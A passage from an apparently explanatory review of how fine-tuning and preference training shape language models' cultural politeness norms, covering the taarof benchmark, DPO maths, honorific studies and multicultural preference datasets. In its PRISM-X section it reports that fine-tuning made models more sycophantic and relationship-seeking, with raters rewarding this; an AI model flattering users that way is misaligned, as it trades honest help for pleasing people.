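The gains were 8 points on NormAd, 6 on BBQ and 2.3 on GMMLU. Cohere's summary for general readers, *The Culture Funnel* (2026), explains that the markers make the culture already in the data more explicit rather than adding more of it. As in the example of the 1,000 emails, a label lets the model keep two norms apart instead of averaging them.

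Extra training on cultural examples without markers did much less. The researchers further trained Tiny Aya Global, a finished version of the model, on the 474,800 examples with a cultural tag. Its NormAd score rose by only 0.2 points, while its mathematics score fell by 5 and its general knowledge score by 1.6. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, though, because Tiny Aya Global already scored 70.8% on NormAd and had less room to improve.

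The NormAd gain also depends on whether the model reasons step by step. When it did, markers lowered the score from 68.6% to 64.7%. This may be because markers and step-by-step reasoning both prompt the model to consider the country, so using both adds little and may confuse a small model. All these results come from single runs.

NormAd tests how well a model judges behaviour, so a higher score doesn't show that the model would phrase a refusal differently. The markers also couldn't add a norm that the original data lacked, because every example began as an English prompt.

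### General competence still grows

Cultural content shrinks after pretraining, but general pragmatic competence improves. *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models and followed six of them through pretraining, SFT and DPO. Each item has a short exchange with two possible replies. For instance, a colleague who is asked whether they are going to the gym might admit to having been lazy lately, or joke that they never do anything else on a Friday. The model has to explain what each reply is meant to do and why someone would choose it over the other.

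GPT-4.1 compared the explanations from different stages. The table shows how often the later stage won.

| Model | SFT against pretrained | DPO against SFT |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 73% | 80% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 72% | 77% |
| OLMo-2 32B | 43% | 92% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 68% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 90% |

Pretrained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters already scored about 6 out of 10 when GPT-4.1 graded them individually, and most models scored 8 or more after DPO. The only decline was in OLMo-2 32B, which did slightly worse after SFT. SFT mostly helped models identify a speaker's intention. DPO improved this further, and explanations that took account of social roles, politeness and what suits the situation also won more often.

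Some of the improvement could come from writing better explanations rather than understanding people better. GPT-4o drafted the reference answers and GPT-4.1 judged the results, so a model that had learned to write like an assistant may have had an advantage. Human raters broadly agreed with GPT-4.1 on a sample, so style probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. But the test didn't require models to judge whether a reply would suit Osaka as well as Chicago, or to write a reply themselves.

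### Whose preferences?

Preference training can teach a model more about politeness in general while narrowing the range of people whose politeness it learns. The effect depends largely on who compares the answers. Ryan and colleagues note that OpenAI's early work relied mostly on English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. Of the four chat models in their own study, three were trained on preferences from GPT-4 rather than from people.

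Ryan and colleagues measured how post-training affects language models' performance on English dialects, using transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word and the other tries to name it. The model had to guess the word from the transcript. Before post-training, accuracy for American, Indian and Nigerian players differed by about one percentage point. Afterwards the gap was as large as 17.1 points. Where the changes were large, no group's accuracy fell. SFT on one Mistral model, for example, raised accuracy by 29 points for Americans, 20 for Nigerians and 15 for Indians. Preference training added little to the gap, so most of it did not come from the raters.

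Post-training also moved the models' answers to survey questions about world affairs closer to American answers relative to those from Jordan, China and Nigeria, but not relative to those from Brazil, Germany and Australia.

These were small models from 2023. More recently, Nayeem and Rafiei found a similar imbalance in the data. Across 21 public post-training datasets, American forms made up 76% of the British and American forms they counted. In the data for preferences, reward models and safety, the figure was 81%. The preference for American forms grew between the versions before and after post-training in all five model families they compared. They can't say which stage caused this, because they compared finished models rather than varying the training.

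Reward models, which learn to predict raters' choices, are less consistent. *Rejected Dialects*, a 2025 study, tested them for bias against African American Language. Yang found small preferences in ten reward models, but their direction changed with the task. On average, the models gave higher scores to the standard version of algorithm problems and the African American version of planning problems, so a developer couldn't correct the bias by adding a fixed bonus for one dialect.

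These studies show a tilt towards American words and opinions, but none of them counted apologies or hedges, so they don't show whether manners tilt the same way. A norm's absence from a model's output also doesn't prove that training erased it. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) found that when models refused sensitive questions about values, their internal probabilities were often closer to local opinion than the answers they gave freely. If manners work the same way, the right prompt could recover some missing norms. A norm that was never in the data would still need new examples.

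## Can fine-tuning teach a model one culture's norms?

At the end of a taxi ride in Iran, the driver may wave away the fare and say "Be my guest this time." The passenger should insist on paying. This is *taarof*, a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people make offers they may not mean and turn down offers they would like to accept. A visitor who thanks the driver and gets out has been polite by most foreign standards, but hasn't paid a fare they were expected to pay.

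A model that replies like the visitor may never have learned the norm, or it may know the norm but not use it. In *We Politely Insist*, Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) looked for both problems by testing five models on a benchmark they built, called TaarofBench. They then tried to teach one of the models taarof, first with examples in the prompt and then by fine-tuning.

### From a taxi ride to a test item

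TaarofBench describes every scene with six fields. For the taxi ride, they would look roughly like this:

| Field | Taxi scene |
|---|---|
| Environment | A taxi in Iran |
| User's role | Driver |
| Model's role | Passenger |
| Context | The ride has just ended |
| Utterance | "Be my guest this time." |
| Expected response | Insist on paying |

The model gets the first five fields as a role-play prompt and writes the passenger's next line. GPT-4 then gets the scene, the reply and the expected response, and outputs yes or no depending on whether the reply meets the expectation. The researchers also labelled 50 replies by hand, and GPT-4's answers matched their labels 94% of the time.

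The researchers took 30 kinds of taarof from 15 academic and cultural sources and wrote scenes around them. GPT-4 produced two variations of each scene, changing the roles, place and wording but keeping the expected response. An argument over a restaurant bill, for example, became one over popcorn at a cinema. Five native Persian speakers reviewed the results, which came to 450 scenes. (The paper gives the number of hand-written scenes as both 100 and 150, but only 150 would make 450.)

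Taarof would be wrong in 30% of the scenes. When a boss pouring coffee offers some to an employee, the employee should decline at first. But when an employee brings a traditional drink from their own culture to a meeting and offers it to the chief executive, declining could seem disrespectful, so a model that refused every drink would fail this scene.

Refusing isn't always right even where taarof applies. A guest who is full should accept a piece of chocolate once the host says "I won't take no for an answer." Other scenes call for playing down a compliment or letting a more senior person speak first.

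### Polite, but not by Persian standards

For a human comparison, the researchers gave 30 of the scenes to 11 native Persian speakers, 11 heritage speakers (who typically learn a language from their family while growing up elsewhere) and 11 non-Iranians. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 8B further trained on Persian text.

| | Scenes that call for taarof | Scenes where taarof would be wrong |
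|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| The five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models did about as well as people with no Iranian background. Their high scores in the right-hand column are probably partly due to their habit of accepting offers, which lowered their scores in the left-hand column, since a model that accepts every offer will be right whenever acceptance is right. Native speakers missed the expected response in nearly a fifth of the scenes that call for taarof, so the benchmark's answers aren't what every Iranian would say.

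The models were seldom rude. Polite Guard, Intel's classifier for general politeness, rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% did what taarof requires. In one scene, a coworker offers to share their lunch, and the model thanks them warmly and says it would love to try some. Training a model to score well on a classifier like this would reward replies that break taarof.

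The models already had much of the knowledge. When the researchers translated the scenes into Persian, DeepSeek V3's score on scenes that call for taarof rose from 36.6% to 68.6%. GPT-4o gained 33 points, Claude 25, Llama 3 about 13 and Dorna 11. The English prompts already said the scene was in Iran, but removing the country made little difference to the three larger models. Miao and colleagues' models similarly made little use of their knowledge about a user's country when choosing units. The prompt's language had a stronger effect than the stated country, as it did for the email drafts in Sakai and colleagues' study.

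Dorna's extra Persian training didn't help with this. In English it scored 40.7%, a point below the ordinary Llama 3. Park, Kim and Kim (2025) similarly found in *Too Polite to be Human* that neither Korean fine-tuning nor a larger model consistently improved empathy in Korean conversations. Since more training in the language wasn't enough, Gohari Sadr and colleagues trained on taarof itself.

### SFT and DPO in the taxi

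Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) requires a scene and a good reply, such as "No, I couldn't possibly. Please, let me pay." The model learns to predict the reply one token at a time, as in pretraining. Suppose that before fine-tuning, the model gives a 5% chance to opening with "No" and a 60% chance to "That's", which would begin a reply accepting the offer. Training adjusts the weights to make "No" more likely, then does the same for each token that follows. "That's" will probably become less likely, because the chances must add up to 100%. But training never shows the model the accepting reply or marks it as a mistake.

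DPO needs a bad reply as well, here "That's very kind, thank you so much!" It rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an old formula for turning scores into preferences. Each reply has a hidden score r, called its reward, and the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B is:

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. If insisting on paying has a reward of 2 and accepting has a reward of 0, people should prefer insisting 88% of the time.

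The older method of preference training, with its separate reward model, balances a high reward against a penalty for drifting from the starting model. A number β sets the size of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. They start from a known result about the best possible outcome of the older method. For a prompt x, the ideal model gives each reply y the probability:

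π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the starting model, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal model is therefore the starting model with high-reward replies made more likely and low-reward ones less so. Solving for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is impractical to calculate because it is a sum over every possible reply. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both replies to the taxi driver and cancels when Bradley–Terry subtracts one reward from the other. That leaves the DPO loss:

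loss = −log σ( β log [π(good) / π_ref(good)] − β log [π(bad) / π_ref(bad)] )

Before training, the model is identical to its starting point, so both ratios are 1, their logs are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.5, and training makes insisting four times as likely as before and accepting a quarter as likely. The expression inside σ is then 1.39, σ of that is 0.8, and the loss drops to 0.22.

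The size of each update depends on how badly the model ranks the pair. Rafailov and colleagues show that the weight on a pair is σ(bad reward − good reward). In this example, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Training therefore concentrates on the scenes where the model still ranks accepting higher.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two replies, so it would also be 0.22 if insisting became half as likely and accepting fell to one thirty-second of its original probability. DPO can therefore teach largely by suppressing the bad reply, which makes the choice of bad replies important. *Rolling With Resistance* (2026) uses this to train models as counsellors. When a client argues against changing, a counsellor can go wrong by giving in or by confronting the client, and the researchers can use either mistake, or both, as rejected replies. A taarof dataset likewise needs some pairs in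 which the bad reply is a ritual refusal, or the model may learn to refuse everything.

### What the training achieved

Gohari Sadr and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 345 of the scenes and kept 105 for testing, with all variations of a scene in the same set. The training replies came from the five models and were labelled as appropriate or not. GPT-4 wrote further good and bad replies, which the researchers filtered by hand. This gave 532 labelled examples, which is very small by the usual standards. They also tried prompting without fine-tuning, using 12 examples, one for each topic in the benchmark.

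| Llama 3 8B | Test scenes that call for taarof | Test scenes where taarof would be wrong | Training scenes that call for taarof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 37.2% | 63.0% | 39.4% |
| 12 examples in the prompt | 57.6% | not reported | not reported |
| SFT | 59.0% | 77.8% | 93.5% |
| DPO | 79.5% | 70.4% | 68.4% |

The percentages imply that 78 of the test scenes call for taarof and 27 do not. The model got 46 of the 78 right after SFT, only one more than with the 12 examples, and 62 after DPO.

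The DPO model had learned something about when not to perform taarof. It got 19 of the 27 scenes where taarof is wrong right, two more than before training, whereas a model that performed taarof everywhere would have failed all 27. The overall scores hide this difference, because a model that performed taarof perfectly in every scene would have scored 74% on the whole test, close to the DPO model's 77%.

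SFT seems to have done poorly because the model memorised its training scenes, scoring 93.5% on those and 59.0% on new ones. SFT made ten passes through the data while DPO made three, and the two used different software and learning rates. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the loss function, and SFT might have done better with fewer passes. DPO may still have a real advantage, because the untrained model's typical mistake is a fluent, friendly acceptance, and only DPO explicitly penalises it.

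After DPO, the model did better on new scenes (79.5%) than on those it had trained on (68.4%). Models usually do worse on new scenes, and these weren't any easier for the untrained model. The most likely explanation is luck. The 105 test scenes are variations on about 35 originals, of which about 26 call for taarof, so a few favourable originals could raise the score a lot. A fairer estimate of what DPO achieved may be nearer 70%. That would still be far better than SFT or the 12 examples, but it wouldn't support the researchers' description of the model as approaching native speakers. It would also be about what DeepSeek V3 scored with a Persian prompt and no fine-tuning, though DeepSeek's score is for the full benchmark rather than the test scenes.

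The results for scenes where taarof would be wrong are even less reliable. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 got 63.0% of these scenes right in the test set and 86.6% in the training set, a difference that must come from how the scenes were split. SFT got only two more of them right than DPO did.

### What counted as a good reply

GPT-4 wrote most of the scene variations and some of the training replies, and it marked the trained models' answers. The expected responses came from published research and native speakers reviewed them, so GPT-4 didn't determine what counted as correct taarof. But a model trained this way may partly be learning to give answers that GPT-4 marks as correct. The 94% agreement with human labels is reassuring, although it rests on 50 replies, and AI judges can do much worse on this sort of task. In *LoCar* (2026), a study of in-car assistants, they agreed with people about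 Korean speech levels 69% of the time, and 94% when a simple rule checked the verb endings first. In *TARAZ* (2026), a Persian short-answer test of cultural understanding, a measure of similarity in meaning matched human judgments better than AI judges did.

Some of the replies that passed are strange. When a friend offers to buy the popcorn at a cinema, the DPO model's reply is a protest that includes "You're a guest in our home," which would probably confuse an Iranian listener. In another scene, a parent whose hands are full of bags can't help their child on the playground, and a friend offers to watch the child. The SFT model's reply turns down the offer with "I'm sure she'll be fine for a little while." Both replies passed because the judge only had to check whether the speaker had insisted on paying or had declined the help.

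Trained models still had trouble when the norm was to keep a preference to oneself. Playing a student invited to dinner by a professor, the DPO model immediately mentioned its zero-carb diet, though it apologised for the trouble. (The scenario is a Thanksgiving dinner at a university in Iran, so the benchmark itself seems to contain some American culture.) A model can learn to refuse an offer by copying a recognisable form, but there is no such form for leaving a diet unmentioned, and a model told about the diet in its prompt will tend to bring it up.

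The test also covers only one reply, whereas real taarof can go on for several rounds. The passenger insists, the driver refuses again, and at some point one of them has to give way. A model that has learned the first reply could still accept too soon in the next round, or never stop insisting. Training on whole conversations might fix this, but the examples would have to show when people stop.

Before any training, the researchersPtested models on 110 pairs of scenes that differed only in one person's gender, where the norm was the same for men and women. GPT-4o followed the norm 43.6% of the time with a female user and 30.9% with a male one, and Claude 3.5 Haiku did so 46.4% and 32.7% of the time. In one restaurant scene, GPT-4o insisted on paying because "it's customary in our culture for the man to cover the meal", although the prompt did not say it was a man. Non-Iranian participants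 gave similar reasons.

A judge that checks only for insistence would pass that reply. The training data included replies from these same models, so stereotypes could have entered it as examples of good taarof unless the researchers removed them. Gohari Sadr and colleagues report the gender comparison only for models that had not been fine-tuned, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning made the problem better or worse.

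### Speech levels in Korean, Japanese and Javanese

There seems to be no published replication of the taarof experiment, and little other work has trained a model to follow one culture's norm in open conversation. Most of the nearest studies deal with honorifics, which are easier to train and score because they show up in the words themselves. For example, *SYSTRAN's Pure Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2016) described an English–Korean translation model trained with a politeness marker on each sentence. In a small test, the model produced the right politeness level 70 to 80% of the time.

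Choosing the right form also requires knowing whose point of view a sentence takes. In *Analyzing Syntactic Generalization Capacity of Pre-trained Language Models on Japanese Honorific Conversion*, Sekizawa and Yanaka (2023) told GPT-3 who respects whom and had it correct the verbs in Japanese sentences. After fine-tuning on 273 examples, it got 99% of simple sentences right, compared with 21% when given only an instruction. On more complex sentences, the fine-tuned model got between 23% and 45% right, depending on the structure.

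GPT-3 often failed to adjust honorifics inside quotations. Suppose the speaker respects Kimura, but Takahashi does not need to. If the speaker quotes Takahashi as saying "Kimura is going home", the verb inside the quotation should be the plain *kaeru*, because those are Takahashi's words. GPT-3 left it as the respectful *okaerininaru*, which would be correct without the quotation marks. More training data improved accuracy on every other structure but lowered it on quotations, from 37% to 29%. GPT-3 is very old and current models may well not make this error, but it resembles the popcorn reply. The model had learned a form and a common occasion for it, and applied the form on a different occasion.

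Javanese has four main speech levels, which differ in vocabulary. "Ate" is *mangan* at the most informal level, *nedha* at a formal one, and *dhahar* in the refined versions of each. In *Do Language Models Understand Honorific Systems in Javanese?*, Farhansyah, Darmawan and colleagues (2025) collected 4,024 labelled sentences, mostly from a dictionary of speech levels. A small Javanese model fine-tuned on them identified the level 95.7% of the time, while GPT-4o without this training did so 53.5% of the time. A program that just looked words up in a dictionary scored 88.4%, so recognising a level is largely a matter of vocabulary.

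Choosing a level for a particular listener is harder. Farhansyah and colleagues gave seven models 160 situations, such as a student talking to a teacher, and had them write one line for each person. The models chose the right level 41% to 49% of the time for the first speaker and 55% to 60% for the second. They tended to choose the most informal level, and adding guidelines to the prompt didn't consistently help. The researchers fine-tuned only the models that classify sentences, so they didn't test whether training would fix the dialogues.

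Choi (2026), in *Research on Korean Honorific Error Judgment Using Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on about 1,500 examples of Korean honorific errors. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, rose by about a third to 0.66. That is a real gain for a very small model, but the task was to spot errors, and Sieker and Zarrieß's results are a reason not to assume that a model that judges language well also writes well.

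Miura, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2025), in *Style-Controlled Response Generation for Dialog Systems with Intimacy Interpretation*, did train a model to speak, and they put the norm into the training objective. Their Japanese chatbot should be polite with a user who seems distant and casual with one who seems close. One part of the system estimates closeness from what the user has said. The part that writes the replies, a model with 3.7 billion parameters, trains on a weighted sum of three losses. The first is ordinary next-token prediction, which keeps the reply relevant. The second pulls the choice of words towards either a polite or a casual language model. The third scores the finished reply:

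loss = −p(distant) × log p(polite) − p(close) × log p(casual)

If the system is 80% sure that the user is distant, a reply that a classifier scores as 90% likely to be polite has a loss of 0.54, while one scored as 90% likely to be casual has a loss of 1.86. The best level of politeness therefore depends on the relationship, which a single "be polite" reward couldn't achieve.

Miura and colleagues report that their method controlled style better than the alternatives they tried, in both automatic and human evaluations. One alternative was to prompt the same model to work out the closeness first and then choose a style. However, the training conversations came from only 19 people, and a 3.7-billion-parameter model may be unusually bad at following such a prompt.

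### What else might change

Teaching a model a cultural norm may weaken its other abilities. The taarof study has no before-and-after test of general ability, but a study of another kind of cultural training does. Jung and Kim (2026), in *Korean Culture into LLM Alignment*, used DPO on 10,000 examples to teach six models to handle harmful requests in ways that fit Korean law and social norms. The rate of safe responses rose by 6.6 points on average. Scores for general knowledge, mathematics and coding fell by 0.3 points or less on average, and scores on a conversation test barely changed.

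That study was about safety rather than politeness, but its method was similar, and both studies trained small add-on sets of weights instead of the whole model. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples of taarof therefore seems unlikely to cause large losses in knowledge or reasoning.

Fine-tuning a model on politeness norms could make it worse at pursuing its user's goals, and general ability tests could miss this. *Rolling With Resistance* found that counsellor models trained to respond more sensitively to a client's resistance can become less persistent about the goal of the conversation. Similarly, a model trained on taarof and writing on someone's behalf might politely decline offers of help that the person needs.

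The most obvious side effect to test for is the use of taarof outside Iran. All the scenes in the standard test take place in Iran, including those where taarof would be wrong, so the trained models never had to distinguish Iranian norms from those of other countries. The researchers had already made versions of the scenes that don't mention a country, and untrained Llama 3 used less taarof on those. The DPO model could be run on the same versions, and on others set in Chicago, where a colleague who says "lunch is on me" usually means it. The results would show whether the model had learned how to behave in Iran or had just learned to insist in any setting.

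## How could one model learn the norms of many cultures?

A chatbot with users in Tehran, Chicago and Osaka needs to learn more than one set of politeness norms. Developers could train a separate model for each place, much as Gohari Sadr and colleagues did for Iran, but companies usually offer the same model everywhere and train it on everyone's preferences together. If raters from different cultures disagree about what is polite, ordinary preference training teaches the model the majority's view.

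Suppose annotators compare two ways of turning down a request for help. The direct reply is "I can't do it this week", and the indirect one is "This week may be a little difficult." Culture A supplies 70% of the annotators, and 90% of them prefer the direct reply. Culture B supplies the other 30%, and only 20% of them prefer it. The overall share who prefer the direct reply is:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69

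In the Bradley–Terry model, which DPO uses, the difference in reward between two replies is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. For the pooled data, this difference is log(0.69 / 0.31), or about 0.80.

| Annotators | Prefer the direct reply | Reward for direct minus reward for indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Culture A | 90% | 2.20 |
| Culture B | 20% | −1.39 |
| Pooled | 69% | 0.80 |

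The model learns 0.80 for everyone. This understates A's preference but still favours the right reply, whereas for B it has the wrong sign and so favours the wrong reply.

The trained model can also be more one-sided than its annotators. In DPO's formula for the ideal model, a reward difference of 0.80 multiplies the odds of the direct reply by exp(0.80 / β). If the starting model wrote the two replies equally often, the trained one would write the direct reply 83% of the time with β at 0.5. With β at 0.1, it would do so more than 99.9% of the time, and the indirect reply, which 31% of the annotators wanted, would almost disappear.

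Recruiting more annotators from culture B helps only slowly. With equal numbers from each culture, 55% of annotators would still prefer the direct reply. A majority would prefer the indirect reply only if more than 57% of annotators came from B, and then people from A would get the wrong reply.

### What the model has to know

The averaging stops if the reward depends on the culture as well as the wording, because the model can then learn 2.20 for A and −1.39 for B. If it always gave each culture the reply that most of that culture's annotators chose, it would satisfy 87% of all annotators instead of 69%. All of the gain would be in B, where the share of satisfied annotators would rise from 20% to 80%.

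Specifying only the culture is still too coarse, because norms also vary within a culture. Suppose three-quarters of B's comparisons involved messages to a superior, where 5% preferred the direct reply, and the rest involved messages to an equal, where 65% did. The average is still 20%, but the reward difference is −2.94 for a superior and 0.62 for an equal. A model given only the culture uses −1.39 for both, so it sounds stiff with equals, as Henstock's findings on Japanese refusals would suggest. The setting can matter too, since a refusal in front of clients may need more softening than one in a private chat.

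Someone therefore has to record the culture, relationship and setting of each training example, perhaps with markers like the ones Sahu and colleagues added to fine-tuning data. In use, the model has to ask for these facts or infer them. If its only information is that 30% of its users come from B, it will again prefer the direct reply for everyone. Even when a model infers these facts correctly, it may not use them in its reply, as Miao and colleagues found.

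The label also has to identify the culture of the right person. When an American writes to a boss in Osaka, a label based on the writer's account would point to the wrong norm.

Ten cultures, three ranks, three degrees of closeness and four settings make 360 combinations for each speech act. No dataset is likely to cover them all, so a model would have to fill many of the gaps from what cultures have in common.

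### Different words or different priorities?

How much of what a model learns about one culture it can reuse for another depends on how the two differ. If words mean the same thing in both cultures but one puts more weight on politeness, a developer could adjust that weight with one number per culture. If the words mean different things, the model has to learn the differences word by word.

In *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication*, Machino, Hofer and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations for British and American English. They studied the intensifiers "slightly", "kind of", "quite", "very" and "extremely".

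In their first experiment, 23 British and 26 American participants read short scenes in which, for example, someone tells a friend that her baking tips have been "very helpful". They rated how helpful the speaker found the tips, and did the same for a version without the intensifier. British participants interpreted "quite" as weaker and "very" as stronger than American participants did, each by 0.28 standard deviations. The difference for "quite" appeared only with negative words such as "difficult". The other three intensifiers showed no reliable difference.

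In the second experiment, the same descriptions came from a narrator, who has nobody to be polite to. The gap for "very" closed, but the gap for "quite" remained, which suggests a difference in meaning. In the third, participants rated how polite each remark was. British and American ratings differed somewhat, but the differences didn't help explain the first experiment's results.

Machino and colleagues then built a mathematical model in which a listener works out what a speaker means by asking why the speaker chose those words. The speaker gives each possible wording w a score that depends on the true state of affairs s:

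U(w) = φ_i × log P(s | w) + φ_s × politeness(w) − cost(w)

P(s | w) is the chance that someone who takes the words literally would arrive at s. The weights φ_i and φ_s set the importance of being informative and being polite, and the cost penalises extra words. The politeness values come from the third experiment. The speaker chooses each wording with a probability proportional to exp(U), and the listener reasons backwards:

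P(s | heard w) ∝ P(speaker chooses w | s) × P(s)

An invented example shows how cost alone can change an interpretation. Suppose φ_i is 1 and "helpful" and "very helpful" are equally polite. Adding "very" raises the informativeness term by 0.92 after great help and lowers it by 1.10 after slight help. In a culture where "very" costs 0.5, the speaker says it 60% of the time after great help and 17% after slight help. In a second culture, where it costs 1.5, the figures are 36% and 7%. "Very" has the same literal meaning in both cultures, but in the second it is rarer and stronger evidence of great help, because the speaker is 5.2 times as likely to say it after great help as after slight help, compared with 3.6 times in the first.

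The researchers compared versions of the model that differed in what they allowed to vary between the two countries. AIC and BIC both measure fit and add a penalty for extra parameters, which is heavier in BIC. Lower scores are better.

| What differs between the countries | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22,530 | 22,622 |
| Weight on politeness | 22,532 | 22,629 |
| Weight on informativeness, and cost | 22,507 | 22,611 |
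| Meaning of "quite" | 22,485 | 22,590 |
| Meaning of "very" | 22,489 | 22,593 |
| All the word meanings | 22,491 | 22,656 |
| Everything | 22,448 | 22,631 |

Machino and colleagues conclude that word meanings and the weights on informativeness and cost all differ. AIC supports this, but the version with the best BIC is one where only "quite" differs, and the version with all three differences does worse on BIC than the one with none. The evidence for different meanings is therefore stronger than the evidence for different weights.

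Removing politeness from the model barely worsened the fit. The researchers suspect that their ratings were a poor measure of social value, or that one number per country hid too much variation within each. The study also covers only two closely related cultures and tests how people interpret intensifiers, not how they choose them.

A single politeness setting for each country may not be enough. A model with such a setting could still tell a British client that a deadline will be "quite difficult" and leave the client thinking it is manageable when it isn't.

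### Preference data from many countries

To learn a culture's preferences, developers need ratings from people in that culture, with their backgrounds on record. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations between 21 models and 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who rated the replies, and links each rating to the rater's profile. However, all the participants spoke English, and the sample leans white, Western and educated. The researchers also told the models to keep replies within 50 words, which leaves little room for an apology, a reason and an alternative.

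Two years later, in *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of these people to chat with four models without knowing which was which. The first was the standard Llama 3.1 8B, and the second was the same model after DPO on everyone's pooled ratings. The third was trained on the same ratings but also adapted to the individual user. The fourth was a Llama model with a description of the user in its prompt.

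The individual version used a method called P-DPO, which learns a short set of vectors for each person and places them in front of the prompt. Its loss has two parts:

loss = α × (DPO loss with the person's own vectors) + (1 − α) × (DPO loss with generic vectors)

The generic vectors are used for people who weren't in the training data. One way to build the conditional reward described above would be to replace the person's vectors with vectors for a culture, relationship and setting.

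Participants preferred both fine-tuned models to the standard one and to the one with a personal prompt. But adapting to the individual added little to pooled training. Kirk and colleagues note that a pooled model can already adapt somewhat, because people with different preferences tend to write different prompts. Pooling probably does the most harm where everyone writes in English and the model can't infer norms of politeness from the language.

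Conditioning on culture also changes the choice of reply only where majorities disagree. If 70% of culture B preferred the direct reply, it would be the majority choice in both cultures. The PRISM-X participants judged which conversations they liked, not which were polite, so the small gain doesn't show that conditioning on culture would fail for politeness. More worryingly, fine-tuning made the models more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user, and raters rewarded this, so training on what people find pleasant could easily produce flattery instead of tact.

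The drafts annotators choose between matter as much as who the annotators are. If a model writes an indirect refusal 5% of the time, a set of four independent drafts will include at least one only 19% of the time. In the other sets, annotators from B can choose only among direct replies, so their choices provide no evidence about indirectness.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found this problem with values. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India about replies to everyday prompts, which differed in whether they stressed tradition or secular reasoning, and security or self-expression. Preferences varied widely within each country, but the English replies of 21 models matched only 41% of them. On average, only 15% of sets of four replies included a traditional one.

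To remedy this, the researchers asked a single model for four replies with diverse values at once, which raised the share of sets with a traditional reply to 60%. They then trained models to favour a particular value. Models trained on ordinary sets beat the original model in about half of comparisons, no better than chance, while those trained on the diverse sets won roughly 70 to 90%. GPT-4o stood in for the annotators and also judged the results, so the experiment shows that diverse replies make it possible to learn a preference, but it doesn't show whose preference the models learned.

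The researchers then used the technique to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same replies, so developers can see how much people disagree.

Community Alignment deliberately varies the values its responses express, but not how direct they are. To adapt it to politeness, researchers could ask a model for four refusals, ranging from blunt to barely recognisable as a refusal, with the same facts in each and a note of who is writing to whom.

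In *Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) used a preference dataset covering 11 cultures to cut one Mistral model's rate of culturally harmful replies from 72% to 3%. Their measure covered prejudice and offensive content but not politeness.

### Conversations between simulated people

Community Alignment's annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour. A cheaper option is to have language models produce the cultural data.

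*CulturePark* (Li, Teney and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt, had GPT-3.5 play both sides of conversations between Lily, an English speaker, and someone from another culture, such as Abdul. Each conversation started from a survey question, such as whether making one's parents proud is a main goal in life. The prompt included an answer typical of Abdul's culture, and everything he said had to agree with it. The researchers extracted opinions from the dialogues, removed irrelevant and repetitive ones, and fine-tuned eight separate models on about 41,000 samples. The training data therefore described what Arabs believe more than how they talk.

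These models beat GPT-4 in five of the eight cultures at detecting hate speech, spam and similar content, and their answers came closer than GPT-4's to Hofstede's scores. In another test, 24 people learned about a culture by chatting with either one of the models or GPT-4. Those who used the CulturePark models did better on a test based on Hofstede's survey, but each group had only two people per culture. None of these tests measured how the models would decline an invitation.

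A later method, CLCA, used data much closer to manners. In *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B play two people in scenes adapted to China, Germany, the UK, Mexico or Japan, such as one in a Suzhou teahouse. Each character had a private goal. GPT-4 filtered out poor conversations, and a model then described the intention behind each turn. In one description, the speaker wants to show interest in another person's project while staying humble, as Chinese norms expect towards someone older or of higher status.

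Liu and colleagues then trained smaller models to continue the conversations and state the intentions. The data linked wording to culture, relationship and setting. But the test used 44 questions per culture from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. They measured how far the distribution of a model's answers was from that of real respondents, using KL divergence, which is 0 when the two match.

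| Llama 3.1 8B | KL divergence | Matches with individuals' answers |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.601 | 31.6% |
| Intentions only | 0.604 | 31.2% |
| Conversations only | 0.570 | 34.5% |
| Conversations and intentions | 0.511 | 39.7% |
| Conversations about mathematics | 0.582 | 32.6% |

The mathematics conversations, included in the table as a check, had no cultural content, yet they produced more than 60% of the reduction in divergence that the social conversations produced on their own. Only combining social conversations with intentions did far better, which suggests that explaining why people speak as they do helps a model learn from examples. Llama 3.1 8B was the most favourable case, and Qwen2.5 7B got slightly worse.

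Liu and colleagues acknowledge that role-play may contain stereotypes and caricatures. All the conversations were in English, so a small model learned how a larger model portrays Japanese people speaking English.

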